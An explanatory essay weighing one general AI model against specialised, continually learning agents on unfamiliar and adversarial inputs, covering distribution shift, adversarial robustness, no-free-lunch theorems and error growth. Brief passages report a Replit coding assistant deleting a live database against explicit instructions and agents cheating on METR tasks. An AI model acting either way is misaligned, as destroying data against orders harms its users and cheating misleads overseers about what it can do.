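# One General AI Model or Specialised Agents That Keep Learning: How Each Copes with Unseen and Adversarial Tasks

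## The two positions and the terms of the argument

Machine-learning systems differ in the range of tasks they cover and in whether they keep learning once people are using them. A general model, also called a foundation model, is a single model that developers train on very broad data (text, images, program code) and people use for many kinds of task; ChatGPT runs on one. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given date. A specialist is a system trained, tuned or engineered for a single domain, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers disagree about which design to trust with important work. They disagree most about unseen tasks, which are of a kind absent from training, and adversarial inputs, which someone has chosen to make the system fail.

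The case for one general model assumes that most unfamiliar tasks are unfamiliar only to narrow systems. Northeastern University's *Context Matters* (2026) gives an example from invoice coding, the job of assigning each bill to the right account. A program trained only on invoices treats words as arbitrary tokens, so a bill for grapes is new to it even if it has handled hundreds for apples and pears. A model with broad training in language can connect grapes with fruit, and so with the account that pays for fruit. If unfamiliar cases are mostly recombinations of things familiar elsewhere, broad training is the best protection against them. A general model also has an economic advantage, because an improvement to it reaches all its uses at once. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued, in what he called the bitter lesson, that the history of the field has favoured methods that scale with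 computing power over hand-built expertise. The large laboratories mostly work towards this kind of breadth. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, describes a system able to do nearly any cognitive task that people can.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue for the opposite position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They reason that data, computing power and network capacity are finite, so a system that uses them for one task has less left for others (the no-free-lunch theorem formalises a related idea). Training on tasks with a common structure can improve performance on each, but conflicting tasks require different changes to the same parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network,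 and this makes performance worse. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, which set a new standard of accuracy with training and an architecture designed for that one problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match it. Because nobody can list in advance every skill that will matter, they would judge an AI by how fast it learns a new one.

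The proposed learner should be able to adapt to a very broad range of tasks, until it beats humans at any task they can do and also does useful tasks they cannot, though the system it turns into is narrow. The fast learning can happen before release. For example, a company could adapt a model to its domain in a week and then freeze it.

A separate argument for changing a system after release is that right answers change over time, and earlier training cannot supply facts that did not yet exist. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take this argument furthest in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. They argue that no practical adjustment of a model's parameters would let it handle some inputs, a limit they call the parameter coverage ceiling, and that the remedy is an agent that looks things up, uses tools and checks its output. Their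 proposal does not require the agent to be a specialist.

### Scope and learning after release

Scope (general or specialist) and learning after release (fixed or adaptive) are therefore separate choices, and real systems exist in all four combinations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is general and fixed, since its parameters do not change between releases. AlphaFold is a fixed specialist because biologists' queries do not change it. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers as they type, is an adaptive specialist because the company has retrained it on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. MemPrompt, a research system, is general and adaptive. It attaches a growing memory of corrections to a general language model and uses the stored entries to alter later answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes it among methods for correcting a model's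 errors.

MemPrompt's language model never changes, which shows that a fixed model can be part of an adaptive system. People arguing about whether "the model" learns often overlook this. Such a system is an adaptive agent if it also acts over several steps, for instance by searching the web or running programs, and feedback in use changes what it does later. Scope is a matter of degree too. Many current specialists are general models with extra training or extra documents, which is why the Northeastern post concludes that domain-specific AI has to build on foundation models, even though its subtitle says that domain-specific AI outperforms them.

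### How cases in use differ from cases in training

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases in a system's training data and those it handles in use. If $x$ is an input and $y$ is the right answer, the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ is how often each pair occurs. It is the product of $P(x)$, how common each input is, and $P(y\mid x)$, how likely each answer is to be right for that input. The kinds of shift differ in which of these two factors changes.

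With new inputs, or covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that has seen dogs on grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", but a model that had in effect learned to look for grass will miss it.

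Label shift means that the frequency of each outcome, $P(y)$, changes while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. For example, far more people with influenza will use a symptom checker in January than in the summer records it was built on, though their symptoms will be much the same.

In concept shift, the relation between an input and its correct answer changes. For example, the correct answer to "Which team does Lionel Messi play for?" changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in the summer of 2023, though the question stayed the same.

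A new task changes what counts as an answer. For example, an assistant that has only summarised emails is told to book the flight they discuss. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts new tools, laws, goals and ways of interacting as distribution shift, and treats even the scoring rule as part of the distribution. Terminology varies, and Tamang and colleagues group a fox shown to a dog-or-cat classifier with a changed relation, though the two need different repairs. A corrected label fixes the answer about Messi, but booking the flight may require a skill the system lacks.

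How easily a shift can be detected is not a reliable guide to how much harm it does. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports experiments on tabular foundation models, which are general models for data in rows and columns. Reassigning the correct answers among the classes without changing any inputs destroyed accuracy, but a detector that monitored the inputs stayed at its no-shift baseline. Skewing the class proportions barely affected accuracy, yet it triggered the detector wherever it altered the mix of inputs. Most real changes are less extreme than reassigning the answers wholesale, but whenever the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, stays the same, the inputs alone cannot reveal that the relation between inputs and answers, $P(y\mid x)$, has changed. Someone must supply correct answers. This is perhaps the best argument for learning from feedback, and it applies to both general models and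 specialists.

It can be hard even to tell what is unfamiliar to a general model. Wang and colleagues point out that such a model is trained in several stages, each with its own data. A coding request in an odd format may resemble plenty of the first-stage data but nothing from the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions. If the model fails in that case, the cause is not a lack of knowledge. Developers often keep the first-stage data secret, so outsiders cannot check what it contains. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) stresses a further complication with agents, whose own actions change the environment they then have to deal with.

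### Expected loss and adversarial loss

A loss function $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures how bad the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ is on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. Training aims at a low average over the training distribution, while users live with the average over the deployment distribution:

$$R_{\text{train}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{train}}}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right],\qquad R_{\text{dep}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{dep}}}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right].$$

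Without distribution shift, the expected loss is the same in training and deployment, and a test on held-out examples estimates it. If the distribution shifts, a low training loss guarantees little by itself. Theorists try to bound the deployment loss by the training loss plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) does. But measuring that distance requires data from deployment.

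An adversary changes the formula itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker alter each input before the model receives it:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the alteration and $S$ is the set of alterations the attacker may make. Cases are still drawn at random, but the model is now scored on the worst allowed version of each one. *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After a faint, carefully computed pattern is added, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. Training against such attacks helps only partly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46%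 accuracy under their strongest attack.

Any adversarial score depends on the choice of $S$. For photographs, researchers usually allow changes too small to see. For an agent that reads web pages, $S$ includes whatever a stranger might write on a page, which is too much to search exhaustively. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes that a model with low expected loss may still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input. It also notes that adversarial loss is computed near known examples, so it is only a lower bound on the overall worst case.

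### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model gets 94% of familiar cases right and 80% of unfamiliar ones, while a specialist gets 98% and 50%. If a fraction $u$ of cases is unfamiliar, their accuracies in percent are

$$A_{\text{gen}}=94-14u,\qquad A_{\text{spec}}=98-48u.$$

The two designs score equally where $4=34u$, at $u=4/34$, or about 12% unfamiliar cases. With 5% unfamiliar cases, the specialist scores 95.6 and the general model 93.3; with 30%, the specialist scores 83.6 and the general model 89.8. Which design is better therefore depends on how often unfamiliar cases occur, and a test made of familiar cases doesn't reveal this.

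If an opponent makes every case unfamiliar, $u=1$ and the general model wins by 80 to 50. This opponent chooses only the category and leaves the rest to chance. A stronger opponent, who can find the particular cases on which each system fails and submit only those, reduces both scores to zero, so the general model's breadth no longer gives it an advantage.

If feedback raises the specialist's score on unfamiliar cases from 50% to 75%, the break-even point moves to $4/9$, or about 44% unfamiliar cases. Combining the two systems would do better still if a perfect sorter sent familiar cases to the specialist and the rest to the general model. The combined score would be $98-18u$, which is never below that of the general model alone. However, the sorter has to recognise unfamiliar cases, and after a concept shift the inputs may not show which cases those are.

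### Ways of adapting a model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on narrower data, which changes its parameters. For invoice coding, the data would be a customer's past invoices and the accounts its clerks chose for them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites a benchmark on which fully fine-tuned language models generally did best on familiar kinds of example, while models given only a few worked examples in the prompt did better on unfamiliar kinds. Real models can therefore show the same trade-off as the invented pair above.

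Retrieval adds information to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. When a question arrives, a search step fetches relevant documents, such as the few past invoices most like the new one, and adds them to the prompt. People can update the system the same day by updating the document collection. The search is the weak point, since irrelevant documents can make an answer worse.

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model, or its search for an answer, to the particular task. In one form, called test-time training, the system makes a small exercise out of the input itself, such as predicting a hidden part of it, trains briefly on that exercise and then answers. Because the exercise comes from the input, no one has to provide a right answer, but the method can only help with an unusual-looking input and cannot supply a missing fact.

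Continual learning takes place after a model's release and is supposed to add skills without losing earlier ones. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Old and new skills share parameters, so training on new skills can overwrite old ones. A model tuned too heavily on invoices, for example, may lose its command of language. One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, limits changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, though *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls its use for language-model agents an extrapolation. In practice, according to *TFGN* (2026), developers who want to add a language or a body of regulation to a released model either retrain it in full, which is prohibitively expensive for frontier models, or add small modules and then face the problem of choosing the right one for each input.

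### Three parts of reliability

Reliability, in the sense used for bridges and aircraft, includes how often a system succeeds, how bad its worst failures are, and how well tests predict both.

Benchmarks usually report average success, which doesn't show whether an agent completes the same tasks each time. Two agents can both average 90% and differ widely in consistency. Over five repetitions, an agent that always completes the same nine tasks in ten will complete 90% of tasks all five times, while one with a 90% chance on every attempt will complete only 59% of them all five times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on every task in two benchmarks, GAIA (research and file handling) and a cleaned part of τ-bench (customer service). Models that could complete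 a task often did not complete it on all five runs. The study's overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and the match between confidence and results. Over 24 months of releases, it rose only a little, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The study covered only two benchmarks and left out adversarial attacks, so its results apply only to ordinary use.

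The worst failures need a separate measure, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% still has an excellent average score. Rabanser and colleagues therefore kept safety out of their overall score. They cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, a much more serious failure than a badly formatted reply.

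How well tests predict a system's behaviour in use depends partly on whether the tests are correct. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, and removing them raised the models' measured accuracy and made them look less overconfident. Prediction also depends on the system and its surroundings staying the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence expires when the model, its documents or its tools change. They would treat every update that a self-modifying system keeps as a repair, and test the system again before relying on it. Evidence about a fixed model therefore becomes outdated as the world changes, while an adaptive system can adjust to those changes, but each change it makes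 to itself puts its earlier test results in doubt.

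## The no-free-lunch argument and the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 the disagreement about general models became a public dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that people are wrong to think their own intelligence is general, and cited chess, where computers easily beat us because we lack the memory to search ahead as widely. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

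Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. Hassabis uses a weaker definition of general intelligence. He considers a design general if it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks that human brains and foundation models both come close to this. Although people play chess imperfectly, he was more impressed that they invented it. But he granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution it learns from.

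That concession removes much of the dispute. LeCun and Hassabis can both be right, because LeCun was talking about what a system with limited resources does well, and Hassabis about what a design could learn with unlimited resources. In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, replied that the idealised sense is the wrong one to use, since people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but nobody choosing between a general model and a specialist needs all possible problems solved. The choice depends on how much the useful problems have in common, which can't be determined from either definition.

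The two men are closer on practical matters than their insults suggest. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence and listed continuous learning among the abilities they lack. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be enough. LeCun said that large language models would never reach that level because they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world.

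### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a fast learner, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, in place of general intelligence. The closest earlier proposal is François Chollet's, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, but they reject his use of human intelligence as the benchmark.

Goldfeder and colleagues judge a system by how fast it learns so that they do not need an endless checklist of skills, but it is not clear that this avoids the problem. A learner may pick up new board games in minutes and new languages in months, so its overall speed has to be an average over some set of tasks, and someone has to choose the set. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. Learning speed is also a poor guide to how badly a skill can fail once the system has learned it.

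### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Several theorems are called "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert proved the one for supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). In 1997 he and William Macready published one for optimisation, showing that any two search methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over all possible objectives. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the 1997 result for the claim that no single algorithm works best on every problem. The supervised version is closer to what trained models do, and a small case of it can be proved with only three inputs.

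Call the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let each have the label 0 or 1. There are $2^3=8$ possible labellings, and we assume that all are equally likely. A learner sees the labels of $a$ and $b$ and has to predict the label of $c$. Suppose it sees 0 and 1. Only the labellings 010 and 011 fit, and they are equally likely, so the learner is right with probability 1/2 whichever label it predicts. The same goes for the other three pairs it might have seen. If $A(s)$ is the learner's prediction after seeing the pair $s$, then

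$$P(\text{right})=\sum_{s}P(s)\,P\big(y_c=A(s)\mid s\big)=4\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12 .$$

This result does not depend on $A$. There are 16 rules for turning the four pairs into predictions, and each is right on exactly four of the eight labellings. The same holds with more inputs, because among the labellings that fit the data, every unseen input is 0 as often as it is 1. Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing the method that best predicts held-out examples. Wolpert concluded that, on this average, it does no better than choosing the method that predicts them worst.

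A specialist is also a learner, so it too scores one half. Under this average, AlphaFold's training method would do no better than guessing on unseen proteins. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a specialist to a general model. It shows that a learner can beat chance only if it favours some labellings over others and those labellings are also more likely in the real world. Researchers call the learner's preference an inductive bias, which can be broad or narrow.

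Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, accept that every purely data-driven learner needs a bias, but reject the conclusion that all algorithms are equally good. They point out that assuming a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that distribution, the labels of $a$ and $b$ in the example carry no information about the label of $c$.

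Even a slight regularity in the world is enough to make some learners better than others. Suppose instead that the labellings 000 and 111 have probability 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. Now $a$ and $b$ agree two-thirds of the time, and when they do, $c$ matches them with probability 3/4. When they disagree, $c$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A learner that predicts a match whenever $a$ and $b$ agree is right with probability $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23$, while one that predicts a mismatch is right only a third of the time.

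### How much structure real tasks share

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real tasks have a great deal of regularity, and much of it in common. They measure it with Kolmogorov complexity. For a fixed programming language, the complexity $K(x)$ of some data $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them. Almost all random strings have close to the maximum. For a random string of $n$ bits,

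$$P\big(K(x)\le n-k\big)\le 2^{1-k},$$

so the chance of saving even 20 bits is below one in 500,000. A uniform average over datasets is thus almost entirely an average over noise. Real datasets are different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of many tables, and on most of the tables the result, with the network's own size included, was well below the size of the raw labels.

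They then asked whether one kind of learner could exploit this regularity across domains. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into small images with one pixel per column, then used these images to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate, and even language models with random, untrained parameters favoured simple sequences.

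LeCun uses the same mathematics to reach the opposite conclusion. In conversation with Google's James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026), he said that almost everything counts as random under any measure of complexity, so there can never be a completely general intelligence. He is right about complete generality, but one learner may be able to cover a large share of the tasks people care about if those tasks lie mostly in the small, simple remainder.

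In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert objects that appeals to the structure of the world are not enough, because nobody has formalised the assumption linking the problems we meet to the algorithms we choose among. A preference for simplicity is a candidate, though no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, a formal measure of simplicity, in general. The experiments also give critics of specialised models limited support, since a photograph network that does well on tables has not matched the best method for tables. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner cannot learn and unfamiliar or adversarial inputs to a model that has learned its problem well. Their reply to the theorem is therefore not evidence that a general model will cope with such inputs.

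### What a shared network costs

The better argument for specialised agents is that resources are finite, which does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorem. But this argument is incomplete, because tasks can share some of the resources they need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge useful to eight tasks takes up 60 units of a network's capacity and each task needs 5 more units of its own. Eight specialists need $8\times65=520$ units in total, while one general model needs $60+8\times5=100$. But a specialist with 100 units has 40 for knowledge specific to its task, while the general model has only 5 per task. A firm that needs all eight tasks done will probably prefer the general model, while a laboratory that cares about one task and has the money will probably prefer the specialist.

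Sharing can also do active harm, which researchers call negative transfer. The gradient $g_A$ of the loss on task $A$ records how that loss responds to a small change in each parameter. Training changes the parameters by $-\eta g_A$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and to a first approximation the loss on task $B$ then changes by

$$\Delta L_B\approx-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B .$$

Practice on $A$ improves $B$ if the product $g_A\cdot g_B$ is positive and makes $B$ worse if it is negative. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) gives two causes of negative transfer: poorly aligned objectives and too little shared capacity. A larger network relieves only the lack of capacity.

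In current language models, the harm from combining domains looks real but modest. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared two models after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), one on mathematics alone and one on several domains. Each attempted the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition 64 times. The mixed model did better on 16 problems and worse on 11, and came out ahead overall. Conflicts can also occur in parts of a network without showing up in the full gradients. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found that the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed almost perpendicular throughout training, yet performance in mathematics later fell. It traced the interference to internal routes that both domains used. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that conflict between chat and mathematics varied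 widely from one module to another, and proposed correcting it module by module. All these tasks use text, however. Protein folding and laundry have much less in common, so combining them may do more harm than these results suggest.

Goldfeder and colleagues interpret the use of mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models, as an admission of this drawback. Each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. There is only weak evidence that individual experts specialise in subjects such as law or chemistry. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites work showing that routing only loosely follows subjects as people divide them, and describes a "standing committee" of experts that serves every domain. *RouterInterp* (2026) compared the tokens each expert received with the make-up of a large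 text collection. For a few experts, one part of the collection was heavily overrepresented, but most received a mix close to that of the whole. Each expert may instead cover a scattered set of very small topics.

However, there is some division of labour inside mixture-of-experts models. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examined individual neurons and found that, for every domain and layer tested, the domain's share of the specialised neurons was higher in some experts than it was overall. The division is untidy, because these experts also served other domains.

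The mixture-of-experts design is weak evidence for specialists, because developers train the experts and the router together on broad data and release one general model. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system could match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". This exception makes their claim hard to test, since one can credit any success of a general model to specialists inside it.

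AlphaFold is their best empirical example. LeCun likewise told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, although he hopes for more generic ones. AlphaFold shows that concentrating data, design and evaluation on one problem can produce a breakthrough, but nobody tested whether a general model with the same data and effort would have failed. In contest programming and mathematics, general systems have overtaken specialised ones.

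### The bitter lesson

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton's bitter lesson of 2019, that computing power beats hand-built expertise in the long run, but they still favour specialised systems because they distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. They argue that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still gain from working only on proteins.

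DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that the distinction is real. The same learning algorithm mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with almost no human expertise beyond the rules, but DeepMind trained a separate, completely specialised network for each game.

Sutton's lesson is therefore compatible with specialisation, but the distinction between focusing on a domain and building in knowledge of it weakens AlphaFold as evidence for specialisation. AlphaFold's designers did both, so we cannot tell from its success how much came from focus. If Sutton is right, the hand-designed part will lose its value. A system may also specialise late in its training. LeCun told Manyika that where experimental data are scarce, he hopes to train a generic model on data from many sources and then fine-tune it for the experiment at hand. The resulting specialist would depend a good deal on the general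 model.

### Do errors grow exponentially with length?

Goldfeder and colleagues make one further charge, against the design of today's general models. These models are autoregressive, which means that they produce text one token at a time, each conditioned on the ones before. Their errors, the paper claims, "diverge exponentially with prediction length". It cites a lecture by LeCun with the formula

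$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n,$$

where $e$ is the chance of an error at each token and $n$ the number of tokens. With $e=1\%$, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that the model never recovers from one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, first accept these assumptions and show that they have a hopeful side. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the longest task it completes with probability $s$ has about

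$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At a success rate of one half, a model with 99% accuracy per step manages 69 steps, and one with 99.9% manages 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, barely visible on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

They then tested the assumptions with a simple task. Models received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, and had to look up words and keep a running total. When models had to answer directly, they did worse than the formula predicted. Their error rate rose as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Larger models were also affected by their earlier mistakes, but the tested models that had been trained to reason before answering were not. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which under the formula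 corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption of a constant error rate. They estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens are crucial, such as factual claims and logical turns, and that errors on the rest become rare as context accumulates. If the number of crucial tokens grows more slowly than the text, reliability falls more slowly than exponentially. However, they have not fitted this model to a benchmark, and their evidence fits it poorly. If a steady 9% of tokens are crucial, the number of crucial tokens grows in proportion to length, and the decay is still exponential, though slower.

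Recovery probably matters more in practice. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decay for a single unbroken chain of reasoning, though it assumes rather than proves that each step loses some information. In the same analysis, splitting the work into segments with resets between them stops uncertainty from accumulating. Agents that run their code, read the error message and try again do something similar.

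One check on the claim is the length of the tasks that agents can now complete. The evaluation group METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Even the lower estimate describes work far longer than the few hundred tokens that a 1% rate of fatal errors would allow.

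The claim has therefore failed as a prediction that autoregressive models cannot do long work. Success may still fall exponentially with task length, but with a much smaller error rate, and this matters for reliability. An agent with an 11-hour horizon and a constant failure rate per hour of work would complete tasks of about 1.7 hours 90% of the time, but it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR fits a different curve, so this is only an illustration. The same arithmetic would apply to a specialist that produced its output one token at a time without checking it.

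## Can a fixed model cover an open world? The argument and two tests

Even a model that could work for days without a fatal error could not report yesterday's court ruling unless someone supplied it. Wang and colleagues build a general argument from cases like this. They object to answering every distribution shift by adjusting the model, whether through robustness training before release or test-time adaptation afterwards. They call this approach model-centrism, and propose instead an agent that can also use resources outside the model.

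### Shift at each stage of training

Because a foundation model's training has several stages, Wang and colleagues define shift for each one separately. Typically the model learns first from a huge body of text or images, then from instructions paired with good responses, and then from people's preferences among its answers. Let $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$ be the distribution of the data in stage $k$. An input $x$ is out of distribution for that stage if it is unlikely under the stage's data, for instance if

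$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x)<\tau_k$$

for some threshold $\tau_k$. It is out of distribution for the model as a whole if this holds at any stage that matters for the task.

The repair depends on the stage. To answer a question about a law passed after the first stage, a model needs the text of the law, while a few examples in the prompt may be enough for it to produce an unfamiliar layout. The definition is hard to apply when a company keeps its training data secret, but Wang's group replies that a system needs only some usable sign that it is handling an input badly. Even that is difficult to get, since language models often give wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and better detection is first on the group's own list of open problems.

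Several shifts can also occur at once. For example, a clinician may ask about a new drug for a type of patient who is rare in the training data, and want the answer in an unfamiliar format. Wang and colleagues call a deployment open-ended if its designers cannot list or bound the shifts that may occur. They infer that no method with coverage fixed at design time can handle such a deployment. This does not follow, because a fixed method can handle inputs its designers never considered. Long multiplication, for instance, works on pairs of numbers that nobody had in mind when devising it. The argument therefore needs examples of inputs that a fixed method cannot handle.

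### The parameter coverage ceiling

Let $f_\theta$ be the model, $L$ the loss function and $\varepsilon$ the largest loss that users will tolerate. For a set $\Theta$ of parameter settings, Wang and colleagues define the reachable inputs as

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta)=\{x:\ \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\theta'}(x),y)]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for some }\theta'\in\Theta\}.$$

If $\Theta_{\text{feasible}}$ contains every setting that a practical adjustment could reach from $\theta$, then $\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta_{\text{feasible}})$ is the parameter coverage ceiling.

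They describe two kinds of input that a fixed model cannot handle. Some questions, such as those about events after its training or the contents of private documents, depend on information that the model lacks and cannot derive from the inputs it receives in use. Others, such as multiplying very long numbers or verifying a formal proof, need a greater amount of exact computation than any feasible network can perform.

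The core of the argument from missing information is sound, though the definition does not quite capture it. Suppose a football match ended 2–1 yesterday. A developer could easily fine-tune the model to answer "2–1" when someone asks for the score, so a suitable $\theta'$ exists and the question counts as reachable. But the developer could just as easily fine-tune it to answer "3–0", and lacks the information to choose between these settings. The paper concedes that a rigorous version would need more precise definitions of "feasible" and of the signals available in use.

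Once someone supplies the score, a model can use it through either fine-tuning or retrieval, though retrieval has the practical advantages of being faster and cheaper and not disturbing the model's other skills. The ceiling therefore applies to models that adapt without receiving right answers or new documents, as in test-time training. It limits a model much less if developers keep retraining it on new documents and users' corrections.

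The argument from exact computation is weaker. Its main evidence is a 2023 paper by Dziri and others, which reported that language models failed at exact symbolic operations beyond a modest size. Models since trained to reason at length before answering can sustain exact computation for far longer, as GPT-5 did in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. A model that writes out a long multiplication line by line stores the intermediate results in its text, so the size of the network matters less. Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a language model that adds to its own context can in principle carry out any algorithm. Any step can still go wrong, so a calculator remains useful, but mostly because it is more accurate and costs less.

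### Perceiving, choosing, acting and checking

Wang and colleagues call a system agentic only if it has four properties:

- It diagnoses whether an input is unfamiliar, and in what way.
- It uses the diagnosis to choose among responses, at least one of which updates the model's parameters and at least one of which does not.
- At least one response uses something outside the model, such as a search engine or a person.
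- It checks its output, and returns to the diagnosis or the choice if the check fails.

If a user asked such a system for the dose of a newly approved drug, it would detect that the drug is unfamiliar and search for the official label. It would then check that the dose in its draft answer appears on the label, and search again if it did not. A clinical tool that retrieves documents for every question would not qualify, because it never chooses how to respond. Besides searching, a qualifying system could split a problem into parts or decline to answer.

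The paper then states a proposition about coverage. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the outside resources, and let $\mathcal{R}^{\text{ext}}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{T})$ be the inputs that some sequence of uses of them, with or without the model, would handle within the tolerance. The agentic system's reachable set is

$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{ag}}_\varepsilon=\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta_{\text{feasible}})\cup\mathcal{R}^{\text{ext}}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{T}).$$

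Outside resources never reduce coverage, because a union contains each of its parts. They extend coverage whenever they supply something the parameters cannot. Wang and colleagues call the proposition "tautological by design" and say its content lies in the choice of resources.

However, the union leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is choosing a sequence of actions that works. An input counts as covered if at least one such sequence exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model alone answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and that searching would fix 15 of the other 20. The union covers 95. If the system always searches, and misleading documents spoil 10 answers that the model would have got right, it scores 85. If they spoil 20, it scores 75, which is worse than the 80 it would have scored without searching.

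### Objections from scaling and from new failures

One objection to the argument is that larger models will make such systems unnecessary. Wang and colleagues accept that scaling has helped models handle many kinds of shift. They reply that returns are diminishing on the most troublesome problems, such as invented facts, and that no increase in size will put tomorrow's news into a model trained today. They are right about the news, but much work does not depend on recent events, and they offer little data for diminishing returns. Scaling also helps agents, because in most of them the language model does the diagnosing, choosing and checking.

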